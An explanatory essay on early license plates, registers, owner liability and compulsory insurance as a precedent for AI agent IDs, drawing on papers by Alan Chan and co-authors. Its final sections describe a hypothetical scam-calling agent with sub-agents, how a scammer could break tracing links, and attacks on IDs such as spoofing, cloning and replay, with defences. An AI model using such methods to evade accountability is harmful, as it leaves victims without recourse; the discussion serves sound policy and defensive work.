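# Vehicle registration and license plates as a precedent for AI agent identifiers

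## The first registration rules: Paris 1893, New York 1901, Massachusetts 1903

A license plate is a mark displayed on a vehicle that can be looked up in a register to find the vehicle's recorded owner. Alan Chan and other writers on AI policy have recently cited license plates as a precedent for identifying AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions in the world, such as buying goods or making calls, with little supervision. An agent can cause harm without anyone knowing who is behind it, and people in the street had a similar problem with motor cars in the 1890s.

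A plate helps someone hit by a car only if a witness can read its mark, a register (the record and the office that keeps it) links that mark to a name and address, someone must answer for what the car did, and there is money to pay for the damage. The rules that Paris, New York and Massachusetts made between 1893 and 1903 mostly concern the mark and the register. They make it possible to trace the owner but do not fully settle what he owes when someone else was driving. They also do not ensure that there is money to pay; that came later, with compulsory insurance.

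### Paris

The Paris police ordinance of 14 August 1893 required each motor vehicle to carry a metal plate on its left side with the owner's name and address in legible writing and the number from the owner's application for authorization. The English version in Transportation History's *1893* ends by requiring that the plate "shall never be hidden". Besides the vehicle's authorization, the driver needed a certificate, which he earned by passing a test. MoneyWeek's *14 August 1893* calls the test and the certificate world firsts and lists the accompanying speed limits of 12 km/h in built-up areas and 20 km/h on country roads.

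Horse-drawn carriages carried plates before cars did. In 1749 a Paris police officer proposed to Louis XV that the city register its vehicles, mainly to help the police track criminals. The proposal had no effect until 1783, when Louis XVI ordered the coachmen of Paris to fix metal plates with their names and addresses to their carriages. In the 19th century Lyon required numbered plates on carriages in one of its parks. The 1893 ordinance applied only to Paris and the surrounding area, so it is generous to call France the first country to register motor vehicles on the strength of it, as Transportation History does.

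A plate with the owner's name on it identifies the owner without an office to look it up, but only to someone close enough to read it, and by 1898 Parisians were complaining that nobody could get that close. The Mataura Ensign's *Motor Cars in Paris*, a New Zealand newspaper item taken from the London *Daily Telegraph*, says the prefect told his men to report anyone who drove faster than 12 km/h inside the city's fortifications. They replied that they were powerless, because drivers sped up when hailed. The item predicted that cars would soon have to carry a number, which a policeman could write down. After a car nearly killed a well-known author and his wife and children in the Rue de Courcelles, he told the Prefecture that he would go out with a revolver and fire at the first motorist who did such a thing and fled.

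This was five years after the ordinance first required every car in the city to display a name, an address and a number. Probably few people could read that much lettering on the side of a car speeding away, and some owners may never have fitted the plate.

France adopted national rules in a decree of 10 March 1899. *Il y a cent ans, la naissance du Code de la route* (Orselli, 2009) traces the decree to a commission that worked from the Paris text. France then had about 2,500 full automobiles and 8,000 lighter "motocycles". The decree kept the driving test and the authorization of vehicles, now on the advice of the state mining service. If the service had already approved a prototype, the owner of a car of that type might only have to file a declaration.

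The coded number followed in September 1901, made up of digits and a letter for the mining district. Francoplaque's *French registrations between 1901 and 1928* lists the Paris series as 1 to 999 with the letter E, then the same with G, I, U and X, which gives 4,995 marks. Paris had used them all by April 1903, when it began doubling the letters. A passer-by can read a mark such as 512-G at a glance but learns nothing about the owner from it, because only the office that keeps the register can look the owner up.

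### New York

In New York, too, complaints about speeding came before registration marks. In 1901, William K. Vanderbilt Jr., then 23, was making headlines for his driving on Long Island, and Kroplick's *Presentation* partly credits that driving for the state's speed rules. *American Pre-State License Plate History*, a collectors' site, traces license plates to similar concerns about drivers' behavior. It explains that there were too few cars to be worth taxing, but if a Mr. E. F. Lowe stampeded a horse, any witness could report the letters EFL to the constable.

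Governor Benjamin Odell signed the law on 25 April 1901. Owners had to register with the state and display their initials in a conspicuous place on the back of the vehicle, in letters at least three inches high. The state did not issue plates. *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry, 2016) explains that the law let owners choose the material, style and color, so some painted the letters on the bodywork and others nailed metal house letters to leather or wood. The Henry Ford's *New York License Plate, 1901* is a leather example with the letters WCS.

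According to Fabry, the New York *Tribune* found car owners "rejoicing" because the same law freed them from a patchwork of hostile local rules. Local authorities could no longer ban cars from a road, or set speed limits below 8 mph in cities and 15 mph in the country. In return for an identifying mark, motorists got a secure right to use the roads. Seventeen people had applied for licenses by 2 May and 715 by September, and the total was 1,566 at the beginning of April 1902.

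Those numbers are small, but they were already too large for initials to identify each owner uniquely. Two letters form 26 × 26 = 676 combinations, and within a year New York had more than twice that many registrations. Adding a middle initial raises the supply to 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576, which is still too few to prevent duplicates among 1,566 owners. That many owners form 1,566 × 1,565 ÷ 2 = 1,225,395 pairs. If all combinations are equally likely, each pair has a 1 in 17,576 chance of matching, so about 70 matching pairs are expected, and roughly one owner in twelve would share initials with somebody else in the register. Real names bunch around common letters, so the true number of matches was very likely higher. The expected number also grows with the square of the number of owners, reaching about 178 with 2,500 of them. Even if a witness read the letters correctly, the constable could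 still have two addresses to visit.

New York replaced owners' initials with state-assigned numbers in 1903. The Cortland Evening Standard's *Automobile Speed Law* (1903) reported on 18 May that the new law, signed the previous Friday, would affect more than 2,500 motorists. Owners had 30 days to file their name and address with the secretary of state, along with the vehicle's maker and factory number. The secretary of state then assigned a number to go on the back of the vehicle. An office that issues each number only once avoids the duplicates that initials can produce, however many cars there are.

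The New York Appellate Division's *People v. MacWilliams* (1904) quotes the law at length. The numerals had to be Arabic, black on white, at least three inches high, with strokes at least half an inch wide. Registration cost a dollar per vehicle. The secretary of state's clerks entered the owner's name, address and number in a book in alphabetical order, which made it awkward to look up an owner by number. People who drove for a living had to register separately and carry their own certificate while driving, so the state had some record of drivers as well as owners.

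A third offense brought a fine of $100 to $250, up to 30 days in prison, and the loss of the right to drive. But the secretary of state's office told the Cortland paper that it would only issue certificates to people who applied, and that local authorities could tell owners about the law. Owners continued to make their own plates until 1910.

### Massachusetts

Several places have some claim to being first. Ott (2026) reports in *When Were License Plates Invented?* that the earliest known motor vehicle registration in the United States is a permit that Boston's park commission issued in 1898. Ott also reports that the commission for Philadelphia's Fairmount Park handed out the country's first plates, which were leather tags, in 1900. Cleveland was numbering cars in 1901. New York was the first state to require a mark, and Massachusetts was the first to make the plates itself.

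The Massachusetts legislature passed its registration act in June 1903. Henry Lee Higginson had petitioned for one in January, according to When and Where in Boston's *Massachusetts legislature requires automobiles to have license plates*. The state originally planned for owners to supply their own plates, as Boston already required, but officials changed their minds over the summer. The collectors' history *Massachusetts Archive* cites newspapers from mid-July on a decision to issue plates "for the sake of uniformity". The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles' *History of the Plate* dates the first plates to June, but its own table of numbers starts on 1 September, the day the duty to register took effect, which fits the newspaper reports better.

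The Massachusetts plates were iron under porcelain enamel, white on dark blue, with the words "MASS. AUTOMOBILE REGISTER" across the top. Each car carried two, and a plate had to be plainly visible to anyone standing within twenty feet of the front or rear. A policeman now knew what a genuine plate looked like, which he couldn't know in places where owners made their own. The collectors' history of the early American plates describes motorists there who paid someone to make up a false number. Chicago tried to stop this in 1903 by issuing six-inch digits in a style that no hardware store sold, but the fakes continued, and the city switched to standard plates in 1904. Massachusetts officials gave uniformity as their reason, so protection against forgery may have been a side benefit. They did see that an official plate was worth stealing, and they required anyone who no longer needed one to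 smash it and obliterate the number.

State manufacture made forgery harder but did not end it. In 1935, officials in New Jersey arrested a group of hit men who had been smuggling duplicate plates out of a Trenton prison, where inmates secretly made them. Any crime committed with a duplicate plate would be traced to the innocent owner of the number. Miriam Pinski, a transport researcher, tells this story in a 2024 essay. She also cites a 1922 canvass by the Automobile Club of Southern California, which found that one in ten Los Angeles drivers was breaking the plate laws.

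Registration started slowly. On 2 September 1903 a local paper counted 2,500 registered vehicles out of an estimated 4,000 or 5,000, despite a $25 fine for a first offense. The total reached 3,241 by the end of the year and 26,207 by the end of 1907.

The Massachusetts scheme had faults that nobody seems to have foreseen in 1903. Car dealers got one number for all their vehicles, so the plate did not show which of a dealer's cars a witness had seen, and in 1906 the state added a letter for each car. The early plates carried no date, which made it hard to spot a car whose registration was no longer in order. From 1908 owners had to register again every January and fit new, dated plates. Between 1910 and 1914 motorcyclists carried a small brass disc on their person instead of a plate on the machine. The disc identified a rider only if the rider stopped to show it, and the *Lowell Sun* reported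 that riders involved in accidents had got away unidentified. The state brought back motorcycle plates in 1915.

### What motorists objected to, and how the courts replied

Early motorists were mostly rich, and part of their anger about number plates was over status. London's cabs and hired carriages had carried numbered tags since at least 1831, so a number made a private car look like a vehicle for hire. Autocar's *Controversy over introduction of numberplates* quotes a British reader from about 1902 who was appalled that his carriage might stand in the station yard "disfigured by a placard proper to a cab".

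Britain's Automobile Club was more tactical, arguing that motorists must either accept identification or keep the 12 mph speed limit. New York had struck a similar bargain the year before. In June 1902, Sir Howard Vincent asked the government to require conspicuous numbers, as in France and the United States, because motorists were causing carriage accidents and driving away at full speed (Hansard, 1902). The minister said he was considering the matter but did not promise a bill.

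When Washington, D.C., proposed numbered plates in 1903, the complaint was about liberty. Pinski quotes a Dr. French of the local automobilists' association: "They will make us suspected criminals and brand us." French thought policemen wanted every motorist tagged because they were too lazy to make arrests, and that the city would tag men, women and children next.

Motorists also went to court. In Chicago they asked for an injunction against the city's numbering rule, which the Circuit Court of Cook County denied in July 1903 in *Slade v. City of Chicago*. Judge Murray Tuley answered the objection that other private vehicles needed no number by calling the automobile "a class unto itself". He had affidavits that drivers commonly escaped from police who tried to arrest them for speeding. He did not claim to know that numbers would solve this problem, but the city council thought they would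 help, and he left that judgment to the council.

The charge of unequal treatment was at first more successful in New York. The 1903 law exempted manufacturers and dealers from registering the cars they held in stock, and a lower court struck down the registration rule as class legislation that violated the Fourteenth Amendment. In February 1904 the Appellate Division reversed that decision. It read the exemption narrowly, so that a car in a dealer's barn needed no number but any car on the public highway did, whoever owned it. The judges added that if the law had let dealers drive without numbers, its constitutionality "might well be doubted".

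Horace Dodge and Henry Ford sued over Detroit's one-dollar charge in 1904, arguing that it taxed their property twice and that owners of horse-drawn vehicles were exempt from the rule. They lost, according to the historian James Flink, quoted in The Voluntaryist's *A Short History of Highway and Vehicle Regulations*. The Michigan Supreme Court then upheld Detroit's rule in *People v. Schneider* (1905), noting that the charge only covered the cost of the figures the city supplied. A month later, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Commonwealth v. Boyd* (1905) that the state's $2 charge was a license fee, not a tax. When Massachusetts introduced annual plates in 1908, owners again complained of double taxation because they already paid property tax on their cars.

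Schneider, the Detroit motorist, also argued that a compulsory number was an unreasonable search and forced him to testify against himself. The Michigan court dismissed both objections in a few lines, holding that displaying a number on a public street was neither a search nor testimony. The judges spent more effort explaining why the number was necessary. Many cars in Detroit looked exactly alike, and some drivers had their faces partly covered, so the most reckless could ignore the speed limit unless there was some way to identify them. The court had no figures showing that fear of discovery would make drivers behave, but called it "reasonable to believe".

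An Illinois appeals court struck down a Chicago ordinance that required private drivers to pass an examination and take out a license. The Michigan judges declined to endorse that decision, but they pointed out that requiring an examination went further than requiring a number on a car.

A number still identified only the owner. The New York judges wrote that the number could be used to find the owner, "and through him the operator", but none of the provisions they quoted required the owner to name the driver or to pay for what the driver had done.

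## How plates were tied to owner liability and compulsory insurance

Negligence law makes a careless driver pay for the injuries he causes, but the car's registered owner may be someone else. In the early 20th century, an American owner was generally liable for a driver who was working for him, such as a chauffeur on an errand, but not for a friend or relative who had borrowed the car. A victim could therefore trace the owner through the plate and still have no claim against him, while the driver who was liable might be unable to pay.

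### The owner who lends the car

On 15 July 1924, Pearl Neustadter crashed her father's car on a trip to take the Cohens to a boarding house. There was plenty of evidence in *Cohen v. Neustadter* that she had driven negligently, but the jury cleared her father after the trial judge told jurors that he was liable only if he had directed her to make the trip, and that his consent was not enough. In 1928 the New York Court of Appeals pointed out that a new state law was already in force when she crashed.

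The new law had taken effect two weeks earlier, on 1 July. It made the owner of a motor vehicle liable for death, injury or damage when anyone drove it negligently with his permission, express or implied. It no longer mattered whether the driver was on the owner's business. Spiegelberg (1925), a New York City judge, heard a similar case in *Feitelberg v. Matuson*. Matuson had lent his car to a man whose friend was driving when it crashed that October. Spiegelberg noted that nobody could have brought such a claim before July.

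Disputes then centered on whether the driver had the owner's permission. In *Fluegel v. Coudert* (1927), a New York Court of Appeals case, an employee had taken his employer's car for his own purposes and against orders, and the victim recovered nothing from the owner. Because usually only the owner and the driver know what they agreed, New York courts presume that the driver had permission. The New York Appellate Digest summarizes a case in which a driver crashed into a house and caused nearly $190,000 in damage. The court ruled that an owner's uncontradicted testimony that he gave no permission does not overcome the presumption by itself.

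The rule still applies, with limits. A ruling in the New York Appellate Digest (2025) confirms that an owner who lends a car for a particular time, place or purpose may escape liability if the driver goes beyond those terms. A negligent driver, or the driver's estate, also can't use the statute to make the owner pay for the driver's own injuries.

Massachusetts took a different route in 1928 and let victims use a car's registration as evidence against its owner at trial. If the victim shows that the car was registered in the defendant's name, that counts as evidence that the defendant was legally responsible for the driver's conduct. The defendant then has to prove otherwise. The rule is still in force as section 85A of chapter 231 of the Massachusetts General Laws.

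The Massachusetts rule is weaker than New York's. The state's highest court explained in 1949 that section 85A shifted the burden of proof but did not change who was liable. An owner who convinced the jury that he had only lent the car to a friend was still not liable. But the jury could disbelieve him, and the victim no longer had to find out what the owner and driver had arranged, which both had good reason to keep quiet about.

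### Leaving the scene, and driving unregistered

Both rules help a victim who already has the plate number. The duty to stop after a crash applies directly to the driver, who can then give a name and an insurer and call for help. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), a research charity linked to the American Automobile Association, defines a hit-and-run as a crash in which the driver leaves without helping the injured, exchanging insurance information or calling for help. Leaving lets the driver evade responsibility and can delay medical care.

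The Massachusetts courts added a severe penalty for putting an unregistered car on the road, and they first applied it to the victim of a crash. Ezra Dudley lived in Connecticut and had complied with that state's motor laws. Massachusetts let such visitors drive there for fifteen days. Dudley drove in on 13 September 1905 and collided with an electric streetcar on 29 September. Between those dates, he had spent part of one day in Connecticut and another at a fair in Vermont, and the car had been in a repair garage for a day and a half. The judges in *Ezra I. Dudley vs. Northampton Street Railway Company* (1909) did not subtract any of this time and found that he had stayed at least sixteen days.

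That made his car unregistered, and a majority of the court held that an unregistered car was a trespasser on the highway. The streetcar company owed Dudley only a duty not to injure him wantonly or recklessly, so he could not recover for its driver's ordinary carelessness. Justice Sheldon compared such cars to a runaway horse. He reasoned that the legislature wanted to protect other travelers from owners who could not be made to pay because they "furnished no means by which they could be identified."

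The reasoning fits Dudley's case poorly. He had followed Connecticut's rules, so someone could probably have traced him through that state's register. He was also the one asking for compensation. A driver with a paperwork fault lost most of his right to sue, even though driving without lights or proper brakes brought only a fine.

Later cases went further. In *Dean v. Boston Elevated Railway* the court treated everyone in an unregistered car, including passengers, as a trespasser. It also treated a car as unregistered because the owner, a married woman, had registered it in her maiden name. The doctrine helped some victims, since the judges held a man who put an illegally registered truck on the road liable for all the direct injury it caused. Motorists who knew of the doctrine had a strong reason to register correctly, but it didn't give owners the money to pay damages.

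### Insurance after a crash, or before registration

Only a quarter of the 20 million motor vehicles in the United States were insured, according to an estimate in *Compulsory Insurance*, a New Zealand newspaper item from November 1926.

Connecticut and Massachusetts both passed laws in 1925 on drivers' ability to pay accident claims. According to PropertyCasualty360's *A condensed history of personal auto insurance* (2023), Connecticut required proof only from a driver in an accident that killed or injured someone or did more than $100 of damage to property. He had to show that he could meet claims of at least $10,000 for death or injury and $1,000 for property. The weakness is that a driver with no insurance or savings could hurt somebody before anyone asked him for proof, and he would still have no money to pay the victim.

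Massachusetts was the first state to require the proof. According to the best account, the insurance professor Ralph Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* (1936), the state had debated the idea since 1919. A commission appointed in 1921 preferred to give the victim a lien, meaning a legal claim on the car that had caused the injury, partly because it feared that compulsory insurance would lead to more injuries. The legislature did not pass the lien bill. In 1925 it passed the compulsory insurance law, which took effect on 1 January 1927.

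From then on the Registrar of Motor Vehicles could not register a car unless the application came with an insurer's certificate of cover. The minimum cover was $5,000 for injuries to one person and $10,000 for one accident. An owner could post a bond or deposit $5,000 instead, but hardly anyone did. The required policy covered death and bodily injury on the state's public roads, but not property damage. In that respect it was narrower than Connecticut's law.

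The Massachusetts policy differed from an ordinary one in ways that matter more than the sums insured. It covered the owner and anyone responsible for operating the car with the owner's consent. If the owner had lied to get the policy or broke its terms, the insurer still had to pay a victim who had won in court. It could then seek repayment from the owner, a right that Blanchard notes is "not, of course, always enforcible". The policy also dropped exclusions that were standard in other states, such as those for races and drivers under fourteen. An insurer that wanted to cancel had to give at least fifteen days' notice and send a copy to the Registrar, who therefore knew when a car was about to lose its cover.

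Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 also required insurance in advance, but tied the requirement to using the car. Nobody could legally use a motor vehicle on a road, or let someone else use it, without insurance against death or injury to third parties.

The American Automobile Association argued that compulsory insurance would make drivers reckless, and that it was unfair to charge all motorists nearly £80 million a year because some could not pay for the harm they did. That sum works out at about £4 a vehicle. The New Zealand item reported both arguments and rejected them. By November 1928 another newspaper item, *A Compulsory Law*, was calling the Massachusetts law a failure because drivers who knew that an insurer would pay had become careless.

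Blanchard's figures do not support this. Between 1926 and 1935, the rate of motor deaths relative to gasoline consumption fell by 32% in Massachusetts, 25% in the other five New England states combined, and 28% in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. He concluded that the law had no discernible effect on fatal accidents. Deaths are a crude measure of careless driving because they don't capture an increase in minor collisions, but a large increase in recklessness should have killed more people than this.

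Road safety experts objected that the law was aimed at the wrong thing. Herbert Hoover's 1924 national safety conference rejected compulsory insurance as a safety measure and recommended licensing each driver, so that the state could take dangerous ones off the road. *Financial Responsibility of Automobile Drivers*, a paper for an actuarial society, adds that the Massachusetts law "says nothing about drivers". It argues that the law fails both to prevent accidents and to provide relief for victims in general, and only partly achieves a smaller aim in between.

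The law's more limited aim was to make it more likely that victims with a good legal claim would be paid. Blanchard more or less accepts that description and thinks the aim was worthwhile. He calls the law "neither a safety nor a compensation measure" and judges it by whether motorists could pay what they owed. He thought it had largely worked by that test, and that insurers had paid many just claims that would otherwise have gone unpaid.

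Compulsory insurance was expensive, though. Between 1927 and 1933, the number of claims relative to insured cars rose by 38.9% in Massachusetts, while it fell by 12.5% in the rest of the country. The average claim shrank by 13.9%. Blanchard thought the law was probably responsible for the rise in claims but could not say how much of it was fraud and how much was people learning that every car had an insurer behind it. The state set the premiums, and from 1927 to 1935 insurers' losses exceeded what the premiums allowed for by $16.2 million, or 13%. One insurance commissioner resigned when the governor demanded rates lower than the commissioner thought correct.

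Because nearly every car in the state was insured and every insurer reported to one bureau, the state could also calculate losses for quite small areas and see where the risk was. In 1927 the lowest-rated class of private car cost $31 to insure in Chelsea, next to Boston, and $18 in Pittsfield, at the other end of the state. By 1936 the prices were $78.15 and $27.50, for somewhat wider cover.

Massachusetts insurers had limited power to keep bad drivers off the road by refusing to cover them, because an owner could appeal to a state board. From 1930 to 1935, owners brought 18,628 complaints about canceled policies and 3,784 about refusals. The insurers continued or issued the policy in roughly half of these cases, often before the board had to rule. The board found the owner "not a proper risk" in only 52 cases.

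### One crash, from the plate to the insurer

Suppose a man in Boston lends his car to a friend in 1930, and the friend knocks down a pedestrian and drives off. A witness writes down the plate number. The Registrar's office uses it to find the registered owner, and finds his insurer on the certificate filed with the registration.

The pedestrian sues both men. The register entry is evidence against the owner, but he persuades the jury that he only lent the car, so under Massachusetts law he owes nothing. The court orders the friend to pay the pedestrian $7,000. The owner's policy covers the friend because he was driving with the owner's consent, and the insurer pays $5,000. The pedestrian has to collect the remaining $2,000 from the friend, who may not have it. If the owner had lied on his insurance application, the insurer would still have to pay the $5,000 and then try to recover it from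 the owner.

In New York in 1924, the same pedestrian could have won the whole $7,000 from the owner, but the owner might not have been able to pay it because no law required him to have insurance. The pedestrian was more likely to be paid in Massachusetts, even though its rule on owner liability was weaker.

Victims could easily fail to recover money from the owner or his insurer. Neither owed anything if the driver had stolen the car, because the owner had not consented to its use. If the witness missed the plate number, there was probably nobody to sue.

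### Uninsured and untraced drivers today

Every US state except New Hampshire now requires drivers to buy liability insurance. New Hampshire still has a rule like Connecticut's old one. It imposes insurance requirements on drivers who have failed to meet their responsibilities after an earlier accident, according to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

Many people still drive without insurance. The Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) estimates that 15.4% of drivers were uninsured in 2023, up from 12.6% in 2017. The share ranged from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. Both states require insurance, which suggests that the legal duty alone explains little. The council, which insurers support, presumes that people are finding insurance harder to afford. Another 18.0% of drivers were underinsured,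 with policy limits too low to cover the injuries they caused, as in the hypothetical $2,000 shortfall in Boston.

Drivers still flee crashes, although cars have carried numbers for well over a century. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, counts 2,758 deaths in hit-and-run crashes in 2024, down from 2,911 in 2023. Hit-and-run crashes accounted for 7% of all traffic deaths and a quarter of pedestrian deaths in 2024. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026) estimates that drivers left the scene of 919,292 crashes in 2023, or 15% of those that police recorded.

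The foundation also looked at who fled from fatal crashes between 2017 and 2023. It had no information on 53% of these drivers, in many cases probably because the police never caught them. Of the drivers who were identified, 43.5% owned the vehicle, so only about one in five of all the drivers who fled is known to have been the owner. Most of the other identified drivers were in another private person's vehicle, and only 1.6% were in a stolen one. The real share of owners could be higher, because an owner may turn in whoever borrowed the car, which would make borrowers easier to catch.

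Two in five of the identified drivers had no valid license. The foundation also cites earlier research that found drivers caught soon after fleeing were much more likely to be drunk than those who stayed. A duty to stop therefore works worst on the drivers with the most serious violations, because they have the strongest reason to leave. Automated plate readers can help police find a car, but only once someone has its plate number.

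When a driver has no insurance or nobody can find him, the victim needs another source of money, which in the United States is mostly the victim's own insurer. Uninsured motorist coverage pays policyholders for injuries caused by an uninsured or hit-and-run driver, and underinsured motorist coverage pays for losses above the limit of the other driver's policy. This protects pedestrians less well than people in cars, because a pedestrian who owns no car may have no such policy. Pedestrians made up 63% of those killed in hit-and-run crashes in 2024.

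Britain has a central body for these victims, the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which motor insurers fund through a levy. Insurers can pass the levy on in their premiums, so insured motorists end up paying for uninsured ones. MIB also works with the police to get uninsured vehicles off the road. Some of the drivers may not know they are breaking the law. MIB's *New research shows young drivers most likely to be accidentally uninsured* reports that 25% of drivers aged 18 to 24 did not know that any vehicle on a public road must have insurance.

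## What Alan Chan and co-authors take from the license plate, 2024 to 2025

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote three papers with various co-authors in 2024 and early 2025 on how to trace what AI agents do. Only one of them mentions license plates, in a single sentence. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person controlling it, which would make it easier to hold someone accountable for scams. They add that "cars are associated to drivers through license plates and registries."

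License plates also came up in *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a November 2024 podcast interview, but the host, Daniel Filan, raised them. Filan asked Chan how safeguards around agents compare with changes to the agents themselves. Chan answered that training safe drivers is important, but even they make mistakes, so some places also build roundabouts. Filan then listed other things that make roads safer, including ways to identify and punish bad drivers, and gave license plates as the main example.

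The January 2025 paper lists traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and camera-enforced speed limits as traffic safety measures. It does not list license plates, although camera enforcement depends largely on photographing them.

Chan makes the license plate comparison only in passing. But his papers do describe a fairly detailed scheme for tracing agents, and parts of it work much like a license plate and a vehicle register.

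### Binding an agent to a person

Chan and colleagues use the license plate to illustrate identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or to something the agent did. Agents are not legal entities, so a court can't order one to pay damages, but the link gives the court a person or company it can deal with. Binding could also help agents do business. A supplier may be more willing to trade with an agent if it knows whom to pursue when something goes wrong, just as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity. In a contract dispute, the link is evidence that the agent made the contract on behalf of its principal, the legal person it acts for.

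Some of this exists already. Banks have to check who their customers are, and many websites require users to log in, so the account shows whose agent is acting. But a login often leads only to a pseudonym, and there is no comparable check when two agents deal directly with each other. Chan and his co-authors also consider labeling an agent's output with the user's identity, but people can remove labels, and a label might reveal the name to everyone. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities instead and might give access only to authorized parties, for example for legal action. This is the paper's closest parallel to a register of coded plates. They don't say who could ask for a name, or on what grounds.

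A plate identifies the registered owner, though the paper states that it identifies the driver. Similarly, if an employee uses an agent on the company's account, the account identifies the company, which then has to work out who gave the instructions. Chan and colleagues think the employee, the managers who reviewed the agent's actions and the company could each bear some responsibility, but they concede that binding does not settle how to divide it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. A binding may identify someone who isn't liable, as a plate could in New York before 1924.

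Chan also co-wrote *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025), which bears on the question of permission that New York courts have long had to decide. The paper proposes that users give their agents a digitally signed credential. A website can use it to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and what the user has allowed it to do, such as buying flights up to a spending limit. The credential would record the terms before anything went wrong, whereas people who lend a car to a friend rarely record theirs. It would help less if an agent stayed within its permissions but still did something the user never wanted.

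Knowing which AI system was involved is no substitute for any of this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intruder that identified itself in a network's logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Anthropic makes Claude, but that is no reason to think Anthropic told the agent to break in. The investigator is like a witness who saw the make of a car but not its license plate.

### Why the papers compare agents to aircraft

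Chan and his co-authors also want information about the agent itself, and for this they use other comparisons. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers. A unique identifier would link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer (the organization that runs the system and offers it to users). The identifier could be a watermark on a picture or an extra line in a request to a website. It could come with an "agent card" that lists earlier incidents, the tools the agent can use and the goals its user has set.

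Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024). Their agent ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which can be any information about the agent or links to that information. The identifier refers to an instance, meaning one running copy with its own user and interaction history, so two people chatting with the same version of ChatGPT have two instances. Chan and colleagues want to tell instances apart because they can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one.

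This paper doesn't mention license plates. Chan and his co-authors compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which regulators and operators can use to look up its maintenance and past incidents. They also mention the serial numbers that manufacturers use for recalls, and the certificates that assure visitors a website's address is authentic. Even *Infrastructure for AI Agents* goes back to tail numbers and serial numbers in its section on agent IDs.

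The choice makes sense because Chan wants IDs that people can use both before and after something happens. The early plates led to a name and address, which people looked up after an incident. Drivers don't check plates to decide whether to share the road with a car. A tail number also leads to the machine's history, which someone can check before flying it. Chan told Filan that identification works even if an agent is bad, because other agents can refuse to interact with it.

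The aircraft comparison also has a weakness, because an instance may not last long enough to have a history. Starting a new chat or regenerating an answer creates a new instance, as if a car got a new plate for every trip. Chan and colleagues would therefore link each ID to the IDs of the instances it came from, and attach records about the whole system, such as its documentation and known incidents. For a short-lived instance, this is more like knowing the safety record of the Boeing 747 model than that of one particular plane. They expect records of individual instances to become more useful as agents run for longer.

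### Tracing a scam call

The clearest example of a trace is a hypothetical case in *IDs for AI Systems*. A user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and has each call people through a telephone service. Each sub-agent gives the service its ID, which contains information about its deployer and a link to the original agent's ID. When the service connects a call, it creates a call detail record linked to the sub-agent's ID.

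Some of the victims complain to the phone company, which goes to the police. The police take the IDs from the call records and contact the deployers, with a warrant for their logs if needed. The police and the deployers then follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and find the user who set it up.

This is better than a plate in one respect, because the phone company records the ID whether or not the victim notices anything, while a pedestrian hit by a car has to hope that someone read the number. The rest of the trace is more likely to fail. Police can identify a car's owner by looking up one number in one register, but here they need records from the phone company and every deployer involved, and the last log may lead to an account in a false name.

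The links between agents are probably the weakest part. A deployer can see when a user starts a new instance with the deployer's own software. But the user can copy text from one conversation into a new one by hand, which leaves no link, or combine instances in his own program, which no deployer would detect. A scammer has a strong incentive to avoid these links, just as drunk and unlicensed drivers have the strongest incentives to flee a crash.

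Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that IDs would save the police time in this case, but wouldn't necessarily make possible an investigation that would otherwise fail. If the phone company had recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, the police could ask internet providers to trace those instead. They also point out that the scammer could choose deployers that don't issue IDs, or run the agents himself. The phone company could respond by refusing to connect any agent without an ID.

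### Altered, forged and cloned IDs

The recipient of an ID needs to know that it is genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of attack, each with a rough equivalent for license plates.

An attacker tampers with an ID by changing it on its way from the author, usually the deployer, to the recipient, which is a bit like painting a 3 into an 8 on somebody's license plate. The proposed defense is TLS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites, which lets the recipient detect changes made to a message in transit.

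ID spoofing means making up an ID and claiming that a particular deployer issued it, as Chicago motorists made up numbers in 1903. A digital signature guards against this. The deployer computes the signature from the text of the ID and a secret key, and publishes a second key that matches the secret one. The recipient uses the published key to check the signature against the ID. The check fails if even one character of the ID has changed, or if somebody computed the signature with a different key. A trusted third party can confirm that the published key belongs to the deployer.

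Instance spoofing is like cloning a license plate. The attacker copies a genuine ID and uses it for their own agent, much as the New Jersey hit men used duplicates of other people's plates. A signature alone doesn't prevent this, because the valid signature is copied along with the ID. Chan and his co-authors suggest tying the ID to each piece of output, and they cite C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to pictures and other content. These statements can include a digital fingerprint of the content, which won't match if someone moves the statement to a different picture.

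An attacker could still copy an entire message, including its ID, and send it again. If the message is an order to pay, the victim might pay twice. Newer payment systems address this more directly. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorizes a purchase by signing a mandate for that transaction. It also describes an extension by Lan and colleagues that lets each authorization work only once.

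A metal plate looks the same to everybody, so anyone who has seen it can copy it. The police can compare the car with its entry in the register, but a careful criminal can get past this check by copying the number of a similar car.

Better technology may lead people to trust IDs too much. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and that the innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive.

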